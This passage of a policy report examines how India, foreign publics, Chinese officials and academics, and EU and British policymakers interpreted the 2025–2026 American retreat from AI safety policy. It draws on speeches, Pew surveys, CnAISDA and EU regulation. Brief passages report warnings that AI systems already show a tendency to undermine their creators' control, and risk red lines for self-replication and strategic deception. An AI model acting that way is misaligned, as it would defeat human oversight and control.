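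It is harder to find a government that changed course because of the Americans. Singapore led tests of AI agents in 2025, but it had also helped to lead the first joint exercise in November 2024, before Trump took office. The South Korean work that Lee listed also mostly began before then, including a 2024 summit on military AI and a UN resolution with the Netherlands on the same subject. South Korea hosted the testing network again in July 2026. This continuity suggests that these governments did not take the American retreat as a reason to stop worrying about AI, though it does not show how worried they thought Washington was.

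### The speech and the declaration in New Delhi

India hosted the next AI summit in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that delegates from more than 100 countries attended, including over 20 heads of state, and describes the hosts' aim as turning the discussion towards "demonstrable impact". Kratsios led the American delegation and spoke on 20 February, before the leaders issued their closing statement, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

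In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), Kratsios shortened the sentence he had used at the UN to "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but suspected that the change was largely cosmetic. He also complained that the UN's new dialogue kept up a "general atmosphere of fear".

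He went further on risk than he had at the UN in New York, where he dismissed existential risk by name. He said that "focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks" would hold back competition, protect established companies and cut developing countries off from the AI economy. He grouped safety itself with "speculative risks" and did not say which risks he meant, so listeners could not tell whether he included biological weapons, a risk his own government was testing models for.

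Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said governments had abandoned for decades out of fear. The comparison supports his argument about lost benefits better than his argument against global governance, because international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear material in most countries and few people blame them for the industry's decline.

Kratsios accepted some regulation, saying that rules to protect the public were necessary to earn its trust. The administration wanted a national law to protect children, intellectual property and workers and to prevent censorship. He also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. Apart from a general reference to security in that initiative, all of this concerned everyday harms. The speech therefore gave foreign officials more reason than the Action Plan had to doubt that the United States was concerned about more serious risks. But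 Kratsios was also promoting American technology, with offers of financing, technical volunteers from the Peace Corps and help for local companies that built on it, so he had little reason to dwell on its risks.

The United States then endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration. Brookings (2026) inferred that Washington might support voluntary cooperation even while it opposed formal global structures. This seems right, but the endorsement, like the refusal in Paris, reveals little about concern about AI safety. Both texts were non-binding, and the same administration accepted the second a year after refusing the first, during the same visit in which its delegate made his most dismissive remarks about safety.

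India had reasons to welcome the American message. It had wanted poorer countries to share in AI since before the Paris summit, which it co-chaired, and Kratsios reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that put India in a "second tier" of buyers. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the event also ended with a "$200 billion boost". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that India presented itself as a counterweight to both the United States and China. That ambition may not reflect lower trust in Washington, since India would probably have wanted a larger role whoever was president. Its government also gained more from American chips and investment than it could have by criticizing Kratsios over catastrophic risk.

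### What foreign publics thought of American regulation

Pollsters have asked ordinary people about the great powers and AI more systematically than anyone has asked officials. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, reported a survey in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Interviewers spoke to 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). They asked how far people trusted the EU, the United States, China and their own country to regulate AI effectively. People could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "no trust". The chapter on the three powers, Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), gives these medians, which are the figures for the middle country when Pew ranks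 all 25:

| Regulator | Trust a lot or some | Trust not too much or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, about the same share as trusted the EU. Trust in the United States and China varied widely between countries. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, as did half or more in South Korea, Indonesia and South Africa, while most European publics did not. Only 7% in Japan trusted China, but more people trusted it than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, which were also among the countries that most trusted the United States.

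The interviews began before Trump took office and ended before the renaming of the AISI, the G7 statement and the Action Plan. Most respondents could have known about the revocation of Biden's order and the Paris summit, but a single survey cannot show whether either event changed their views.

Pew surveyed more people in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, covers 37 countries, and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) gives a sample of more than 50,000 people, interviewed from February to June. The newspaper reported that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, quickly used the result in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), but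 its summary refers to 12 countries and regions, so the headline does not describe the whole sample of 37. Pew's 2025 survey did not include any of the places the newspaper listed, so their answers cannot show that trust shifted from the United States to China over the year. Measuring a shift would require comparing the same 25 countries in both surveys.

Even a clear fall in trust would not show that people thought Washington had stopped caring about catastrophe. Pew asked whether each power would regulate AI effectively, which depends on competence and honesty as well as concern. Someone might think American officials fear AI but are too close to the technology companies to control them. Respondents may also have been thinking of jobs, privacy or fake videos rather than biological weapons. Results also depend heavily on wording and method. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their own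 country to regulate AI, while dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, took a figure of 31% from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, evidently from a different survey.

Trust in the United States to regulate AI also varied with people's views of AI, their politics and their views of the United States. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right did, compared with 15% of those on the left. In Turkey, the figures were 57% among people with a favourable view of the United States and 12% among those with an unfavourable view.

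The Turkish figures show how trust in American AI regulation could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Among Turks who view the United States favourably, 57% trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who view it unfavourably. If, hypothetically, 40% of Turks held a favourable view and 60% an unfavourable one, overall trust would be 30% (0.4 × 57 + 0.6 × 12). If a trade dispute then reduced the favourable share to 30%, and the people who changed sides adopted the typical answers of their new group, trust would fall to 25.5%.

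Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) found that a median of only 23% of adults across 36 countries had confidence in Trump's leadership of world affairs that year, and that favourable views of the United States had declined in many places. If trust in American AI regulation also fell over the same period, that was probably largely because of this broader decline, and had little to do with what Kratsios said about existential risk.

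## Chinese readings of American policy in 2025

China is the only country whose developers come close to the American frontier, so its estimate of how much Americans worry about catastrophic AI risk matters more than any other country's. After the retreat, some Chinese observers concluded that Washington cared less about this risk than they had thought. Some saw no change, because they already regarded American safety talk and chip controls as tools for containing China. Others lost faith in the American government but still took American scientists and companies seriously. University experts wrote most clearly that American concern had fallen, while officials talked about rivalry and cooperation and rarely mentioned American fears.

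### What leaders and diplomats said

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier and China's top science and technology official, addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, Ding called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a highly likely but neglected danger. He promised that China would not compete recklessly, and compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must trust before accelerating. Concordia AI took the phrase "gray rhino" seriously because Chinese leaders seldom apply it to particular risks, and its earlier uses in finance accompanied government action.

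Trump had revoked Biden's order only the day before, too late to affect a speech that Chinese officials must already have prepared. Ding may have been anticipating Trump, or responding to the export controls that Biden's officials had kept expanding. In either case he was warning about a race. Two governments can race while both fear the technology, so his warning does not show that he thought Americans were unafraid of it.

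Other senior officials spoke about AI over the next nine months. In the table below, the ambassador's remark comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The rest come from Concordia AI's newsletters, including its *Special Edition* (2025) on a conference in Shanghai and *AI Safety in China #23* (2025).

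| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Message | Bearing on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier, in Paris | Countries should use AI for good, keep it secure and improve global governance | None |
| March | Xie Feng, ambassador to Washington | AI could open "Pandora's box", so the two countries should cooperate on governing it | Possible partner |
| 26 July | Li Qiang, premier, in Shanghai | Humans should always control AI; countries need more agreement on balancing development and safety | None |
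| 24 September | Ma Zhaoxu, vice foreign minister, at the UN Security Council | Major powers should prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons and stop terrorists misusing AI | One of the powers addressed |
| 30 October | Xi Jinping, to Trump in South Korea | The two countries have "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields | Possible partner |

None of these statements, as reported, addresses how worried Americans were. Ma had the best opportunity, because he spoke at the meeting where Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk". The next day he supported the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI and promoted a Chinese proposal for a new international organisation. Concordia AI's account includes no complaint from him that Washington was ignoring a danger.

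Xi's remark shows little more than that Beijing had not ruled out talks with Washington. He did not elaborate, and cooperation in AI could mean trading chips as easily as preventing accidents. The American side did not acknowledge that the two presidents had discussed AI. The presidents also agreed on a one-year trade truce at that meeting, so Xi had good reason to sound friendly.

The rank of China's envoy to Paris is similarly hard to interpret. China had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley and now sent Zhang, a Politburo member, as Xi's special representative. But France had invited several dozen heads of state, and protocol may explain the choice better than any new interest in safety.

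Officials were more willing to criticise American economic power, usually without naming the country. Yin Hejun, the science minister, told a meeting of ministers in July that technological monopolies and unequal access to AI were major challenges. In a white paper on national security in May, the government opposed "overstretching" the concept, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). The ambassador to London used almost the same words that month about people in Britain who might obstruct scientific cooperation. These complaints concerned being shut out of markets and research. State media covered the launch of China's own AI safety body extensively, which let them promote China's role without having to judge America's.

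### Distrust from before 2025

Vance's speech at the Paris summit shocked some Chinese attendees, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author went to several side events. They were surprised mainly by his attack on European technology regulation, because many had assumed the United States and the EU agreed on how to govern AI safety. This suggests they had regarded Biden's safety policy as a real programme that America shared with its allies.

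The newsletter Geopolitechs describes the Chinese delegation's view that Washington had long tried to isolate China from global AI governance and bring Europe into its camp. The delegation saw the network of AI safety institutes as an attempt to standardise testing within the West and so create a working system of rules without China. The newsletter expected little change in this direction under Trump. China belonged to neither the network nor the smaller testing group at Bletchley, which gave Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion, although the British had invited China to the Bletchley summit itself.

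A Chinese official with this distrust could still believe that Biden's advisers sincerely feared dangerous models, while also thinking that they preferred to write the tests without China. A frightened government may be especially unwilling to show a rival how it tests its most capable systems.

Chip controls did more to support the containment view. In the Chinese-language article *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025), two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, describe an American habit of staying ahead by holding rivals back. They write that Trump's aim had shifted from keeping a lead to making it permanent, and they interpret even the loosening of controls this way. In July 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling certain chips to China in return for about 15% of the revenue. Lu and Cai saw this as a way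 to take market share from Huawei, track where the chips went, and earn money for the American government. Their interpretation fits Yarhi-Milo's finding about leaders who already distrust a rival.

Most of this evidence dates from after the retreat, so hindsight may exaggerate how much Chinese observers had distrusted Washington before it. An essay from December 2024 gives a better idea of earlier thinking. It was written by the head of the office of a national security research centre within the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. According to Concordia AI, the essay called for measures against the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for an international governance body under the UN. It also listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk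 in its own right. Concordia AI does not report whether the essay discussed American sincerity. But anyone who saw falling behind as a security risk already had a reason to keep pace, whatever they thought of Biden's executive order.

Low trust before 2025 would also explain why a change of opinion might not change policy. In a stag hunt, a government with a threshold of two-thirds presses ahead whenever it puts the chance of its rival's restraint below two-thirds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials put the chance of American restraint at 30% under Biden and 15% under Trump. Their estimate would have halved, but pressing ahead would have been the better choice under both presidents.

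### What experts wrote about Trump's policy

Chinese academics compared the two presidents much more openly than officials did. Lu and Cai write that Biden pursued technological advantage while building a system of safety governance based on Order 14110, OMB's rules for federal agencies and the AISI's standards. In a table of American policies, they record that Biden attached great importance to safety, ethics and civil rights, while Trump plays down general ethical requirements in favour of managing particular high-risk uses, a change they call "de-ethicization". Citing Vance's line about "hand-wringing", they conclude that Trump explicitly put competitive advantage above safety.

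Lu and Cai made the clearest Chinese statement from 2025 that American concern about AI safety had fallen, and their reading is fairly careful. They noticed that OMB's revised memoranda kept some risk management, and inferred that Trump's officials could not turn all their rhetoric into policy because they had to balance industry's demand for fewer rules against the dangers of having none.

Xiao Qian (2025) saw more continuity in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, an article that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy reposted from the website China-US Focus. Xiao thought that Trump and Biden both wanted to keep America's technological lead but differed over how to do it. Trump's method was "permissionless innovation", which puts progress ahead of precaution. Xiao attributed this to the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and investors, and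 named David Sacks as a central author of both the executive orders and the AI Action Plan. This explanation implies that American policy would probably change again if those people lost influence.

The article does not mention the Action Plan's proposals to test whether frontier models could help with weapons, or to fund research on controlling AI. These proposals were some of the best evidence that year that the administration took catastrophic risk seriously. Xiao may have left them out because the article was about industry and infrastructure, but a Chinese reader who relied on it would have thought Washington less concerned about such risks than the plan showed.

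Lu and Cai made a different mistake that could also have lowered a reader's estimate. They write that Trump revoked Biden's order through Order 14179 of 23 January, which they place on the first day of his term. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo of Fudan University make a similar error about the date in *From Technology to Power* (2026). Trump had revoked it on 20 January, in a list of 78 actions, without giving any reason specific to AI. A reader who thinks the revocation came in an order devoted to AI will naturally assume that the White House considered Biden's safety provisions and rejected them.

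Cai and Wang drew the sharpest contrast between the presidents, although they published after another year of events. They write that Biden treated controlling risk as no less important than developing the technology. They accept that his officials feared misuse, bias and loss of control would damage American society and weaken the country in its contest with authoritarian states such as China. Trump, they argue, treats AI as a form of national and personal power and puts power ahead of safety when the two conflict, which they think makes loss of control and misuse more likely. They also cite an October 2025 study by Pan Yuxiang, which analysed policy texts and found Trump's second-term strategy more confrontational and less focused on governance.

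Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, a security-linked think tank, was harsher about American motives. In an interview that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, she said that Washington saw China's rise as a "tech war", as it had once seen the Soviet Union and Japan. She described its strategy as deregulation at home and technology diplomacy with a small group of allies abroad. Although she regarded the United States chiefly as an opponent, she also warned that people could lose control of advanced, self-learning systems, and that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other. The summary does not record whether she thought Americans shared these fears.

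American reports of Chinese opinion can mix the reporter's views with the speaker's. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes a talk by an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. The expert said that the Chinese government was very concerned about AI's social, cultural and political effects, and that the idea of human-level AI was not driving Party policy. Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that Chinese leaders appear more concerned about governing AI than American politicians do. That comparison seems to be Kulacki's own, and it is mainly about social disruption.

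Judging from these writings, several Chinese specialists probably thought less of American concern about AI safety at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. The writings don't prove this, since the same people might have been just as critical of Biden while he was in office. Lu and Cai submitted their article in July 2025, when Biden's policy looked better by comparison with Trump's.

### American scientists and companies

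Chinese institutions continued to learn from American companies after the US administration changed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed an industry alliance's voluntary safety commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, then asked the firms to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out. According to Concordia AI, CAICT encouraged the firms to share their risk evaluation methods and referred to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that CAICT did not see all American safety work as a trick to slow China down.

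Personal contact also continued. In July 2025 Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Microsoft adviser Craig Mundie. Later that week Chinese and Western scientists issued the "Shanghai Consensus", warning that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for safety assurances from frontier developers and for verifiable international red lines. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and advises Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

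Lu and Cai recommended relying on such channels because they thought official cooperation would be extremely hard under Trump. They recalled that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft's research arm had kept working together during his first term. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that joint research intensified while policy cooperation broke down. It cites twelve rounds of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua since 2019, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms, and five meetings of the scientists behind the Shanghai Consensus. Three of those meetings took place before Trump returned to office, so these examples are better evidence that joint research continued than that it intensified.

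However, Chinese experts did not fully separate the companies from the state. Xiao emphasised how many technology executives had taken posts in the administration. Cai and Wang thought Trump had turned companies from objects of regulation into partners in exercising national power. But they also described how, in March 2026, Anthropic opposed the US military's use of its products for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk. They concluded from the dispute that Trump cares more about securing power than about technical safety, and that companies are racing, willingly or not, while safety work is neglected.

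### CnAISDA

China's most visible act on AI safety in early 2025 was launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founders described it as China's counterpart to the AISIs. The founders included Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three state-backed laboratories, CAICT and another government-affiliated think tank.

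The idea for a Chinese institute predates Trump's revocation of Biden's order, although the launch came three weeks after it and on the same days as Vance's visit. Singer and colleagues show from interviews and Chinese documents that Chinese experts had been working on the idea since Britain and the United States created their institutes in late 2023. Several Chinese scientists spoke in favour of a national institute at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. A month later the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role. That September, before the American election, the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese network for AI development and safety. The American example of 2023 therefore did influence China, even though Washington was losing interest in its own institute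 by the time China launched a counterpart.

At the launch, the founders circulated a document that was bolder than the Paris statement, asking for warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and for safety institutes to work alongside the UN. Some of them had argued this way for years. Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues think that these experts are genuinely concerned, but that the Party's support may come largely from wanting to join international discussions.

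The association's resources fit that explanation. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. The association used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" first, while its Chinese name puts "development" first. Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat and said it was unlikely to test models soon. In July, however, an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the founders had government support, which only people close to the association had claimed until then.

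Fu Ying, the association's main public champion, published an article about it the day after the Paris summit ended. She wrote that few people could see much promise in scientific cooperation while geopolitical tensions continued, but urged the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks. She blamed rivalry and did not accuse the Americans of indifference. She also defended openly released models, a Chinese strength, against Bengio's warning that they could be dangerous. In March the American government made contact harder by adding the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's founders, to a list of organisations to which American companies may not sell technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, but scientists may avoid it if they are unsure what the law allows.

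### The Shanghai plan of July 2025

On 26 July, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its 13 proposals include shared platforms for safety testing, mutual recognition of test results between countries, a worldwide system for sharing information about threats, emergency response, guidelines for openly released models, and more research on safety and interpretability. The plan gives the UN the central role. Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, with headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai.

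China released its plan three days after the American one, which gave journalists and diplomats a reason to compare them, but it holds the conference every year and almost certainly began writing its plan before the American one appeared. Both plans recommend testing and interpretability research. They differ most over who should govern AI and whose technology other countries should buy. The organisers issued the Chinese plan in the conference's name, without the direct authority of the central government, and Concordia AI could not identify any body responsible for carrying it out. The American plan gave specific tasks to named agencies.

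The conference is one crude measure of whether Chinese interest in safety rose as America's fell. Concordia AI, which held its own forum there and had reason to look for encouraging signs, nevertheless counted only 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024. Li's main points were also very similar to those in his 2024 speech. But CnAISDA organised the conference's first flagship session focused on safety, where CAICT's head warned that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, said that systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control.

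Much of what Chinese officials said in Shanghai was about access to AI, including help for poorer countries and the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. This campaign began before Trump's return, with a Chinese resolution at the UN in July 2024 and a group of friendly governments formed that December. It gives China influence and future customers, whether or not its leaders fear catastrophe. The American retreat made the campaign easier because China's rival had publicly rejected global governance.

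### Whether the two countries switched positions

China Focus says that when Kratsios rejected global governance at the UN and China endorsed it, the two countries reversed their roles from two years earlier. This is only partly true, because China already preferred to govern AI through the UN in 2023. It published its Global AI Governance Initiative that October, weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States had joined voluntary declarations and built a testing network among friendly governments, but it had never offered to accept central international control. American officials greatly changed their position on warnings about catastrophe, while Chinese diplomats mostly repeated theirs to a more receptive audience.

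The claim is stronger if it refers to how leaders treated AI safety at home. In February 2025 the Chinese government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under its national emergency plan, and Xi discussed AI at a Politburo meeting on public security. In April the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. No comparable American leader was speaking like this. But at the same session Xi told officials to pursue self-reliance and emphasise applications, and a government can prepare for emergencies without slowing its developers.

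Chinese rules gave little weight to catastrophic risk. In April the authorities issued three national standards on the security of generative AI, which companies in practice have to follow to register their services. The main standard covers 31 risks, including discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". An early technical document had also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. According to Concordia AI, the drafters removed this passage before the first public draft, about a year before the April release, and did not restore it. The standards committee planned other standards on loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing the guide it had proposed on the subject. The government's legislative plan for 2025 also no longer included a draft AI law, although the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argued that officials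 had not given up and were turning to smaller, faster rules.

Company practice was weaker still. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers, reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. CAICT published examples of how companies were carrying out the Chinese commitments, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one firm did. There is also some doubt about who had signed. Concordia AI says that five companies joined the original 17 when the alliance updated the commitments in July, but AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek, one of the 17 and the country's best-known developer, was missing from the second round.

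The best Chinese safety work came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. In July, the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines for dangers such as biological weapons, self-replication and strategic deception, and tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against it. The lab ran the tests with software from the British institute. AI Frontiers called this a significant step but judged that such work remained far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain. CAISI was still testing frontier models in the United States after dropping "safety" from its name, while China's CnAISDA was not yet equipped to run tests.

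## European and British policy after the American retreat

Unlike several Chinese academics, European officials seldom compared Trump's safety policy directly with Biden's. They complained about tariffs, American attacks on their rules for online speech and their dependence on American technology, but said little about whether the US government still feared an AI catastrophe. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the EU dropped a proposed law on AI liability, published a code of practice for general-purpose models and postponed parts of its AI Act, while Britain removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

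Each of these moves has three plausible explanations. Europeans may have copied the Americans or given in to them, done what they already wanted to do, or protected themselves against an ally they no longer trusted. The third explanation would imply a lower opinion of the United States, though perhaps only of its reliability.

### What Europeans said about Washington

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, the European Parliament's first debate was about enforcing the Digital Services Act against foreign interference and "biased algorithms", according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings of 21 January 2025* (2025). Members had presumably chosen the subject earlier, but online speech remained one of the main issues in their dispute with Washington all year.

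Three weeks later in Paris, Ursula von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance, who had just said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Her prepared text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), calls the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety" and credits the earlier summits with "a shared consensus that AI will be safe". Vance clearly no longer shared that consensus, but her staff had probably written the line before they heard him, so it does not show how she reacted to his speech. Fortune (2025) reported that she also said that "safety is in the interest of business" and that "we have to cut red tape". DW noted that she used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once.

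Analysts close to Brussels thought the new administration had changed minds there, mainly about dependence on American technology. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, wrote that American belligerence had convinced many officials that this dependence was a real vulnerability. They asked what would happen if Trump stopped Microsoft from sending security updates to European computers until Brussels did as he wanted. This fear of coercion is separate from concern about US AI safety policy, since even a president who was terrified of AI could coerce Europe just as easily.

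Some of this distrust began under Biden. In January 2025 his administration issued an export rule that would have restricted sales of advanced chips to many European countries, and Trump later repealed it. *Transatlantic Forum on GeoEconomics*, from Atlantik-Brücke, a German association that promotes ties with the United States, cites the rule as an example of inconsistent American decisions that left Europeans "scrambling to adapt".

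Think tanks were more willing to discuss American concern. CEPA, a Washington institute that studies Europe, wrote that Biden's government had shared many European worries about AI, and that Trump's Action Plan would put pressure on Europe by abandoning safeguards. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation linked to the Green party, described Trump's aim as high-speed development "regardless of safety and ethics considerations". Both judgments are too sweeping, because the Action Plan called for tests of whether frontier models could help people make weapons. The Böll analysis also dealt mostly with other harms, such as lost privacy, the energy that data centres use and the deaths of teenagers after conversations with chatbots, and mentioned loss of control only near the end, citing Geoffrey Hinton.

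By the spring of 2026, some European politicians were discussing dangerous AI models together with Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. In a parliamentary debate on cybersecurity on 19 May, the main groups warned that Europe relied on foreign companies for advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe. Four groups, from the centre-right EPP to The Left, asked for a European strategy on the risks. Michał Wawrykiewicz, a Polish member of the EPP, said that public safety was at stake. The members evidently took AI-assisted hacking seriously. They proposed building European models, which would reduce dependence on the United States whatever its government thought about the danger. *Plenary round-up* (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026) records that the Parliament returned to digital sovereignty and resilience on AI the following month.

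### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the damage, which is hard when the AI system is opaque and the company holds the records. Under the proposal, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, the court would also presume that the company's fault had caused the harm unless the company rebutted this.

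Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains what the directive would have added to the EU's revised law on defective products. That law covers injury, damaged property and lost data but excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help someone who lost money because a faulty system rejected their loan application. It also protects manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. This second gap matters for frontier models, whose behavior sometimes surprises their developers. The directive would have made it easier to use national law in such cases. A study for the Parliament in September 2024 had recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI.

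The withdrawal therefore removed a modest incentive for caution, but not any duty to test a model. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic it had helped cause.

The Commission announced the planned withdrawal of the AI liability directive on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that officials had added the directive to the list of withdrawals in the final version of the Commission's annual programme. This late addition is the best evidence of American influence. The speech is unlikely to have changed the programme within hours, but the administration's views were already well known, and the Commission may have wanted to show that it was listening.

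Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Financial Times that American pressure was not the reason for withdrawing the AI liability directive (Gülen, 2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped* (2025) reports that Virkkunen had pushed strongly for the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify rules, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was not fully invested in defending it. On 10 February, the day before Vance's speech, Macron had also promised lighter European regulation (China Daily, *France, EU promise to cut red tape on AI*, 2025).

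The directive also had opponents in the Parliament, where a draft committee opinion from January called it "premature and unnecessary" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering it through the Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would benefit only large technology companies. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič replied that the withdrawn proposals had been stuck, sometimes for years (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*).

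Šefčovič's explanation is only partly convincing. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, legislators had suspended work until they finished the AI Act, and the Commission had sent them an updated text in July 2024. Poland, which chaired meetings of EU governments in early 2025, wanted to continue work on the proposal. The Commission gave it up seven months after revising it. But a new team of commissioners, including Virkkunen, had taken office in December 2024, and that may explain the decision just as well as Trump's return does.

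Mügge and Saari saw the withdrawal as a sign of "dissensus", meaning that nobody could gather enough support to save the proposal. Their reading seems right. American pressure may have affected the timing, but the EU could easily have dropped the directive without it. Distrust of Washington explains very little, since the directive would have applied to American companies as well as European ones. The Commission completed the withdrawal in October 2025.

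### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The code of practice is a better test of American influence, because American officials asked the EU to abandon it. The AI Act is vague about how developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024, before the American election, to write a voluntary code that would fill in the details. About 1,000 participants commented on the drafts.

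In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code. A person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act unless it addressed the American objections (carried in The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025)). The Commission decided to go ahead, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. It missed its 2 May deadline, which an official in its AI Office attributed to requests for more consultation. The same official had noticed no change in American companies' attitude since Trump took office, Kroet (2025) reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*.

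The Commission published the code on 10 July, two weeks before the White House published its Action Plan. CSET (2025) explains that the chapter on safety and security requires a developer always to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and defines that level by measurable capabilities. Before a release, it tests the model, works out how each danger could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. If any risk is above the limit, the developer has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

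CSET judged that these requirements went far beyond what companies were then doing. Their weaknesses are that each developer sets its own limit and has to publish summaries of its safety documents only in certain circumstances. Even so, the EU wrote loss of control into its guidance a month after Lutnick left it out of CAISI's tasks.

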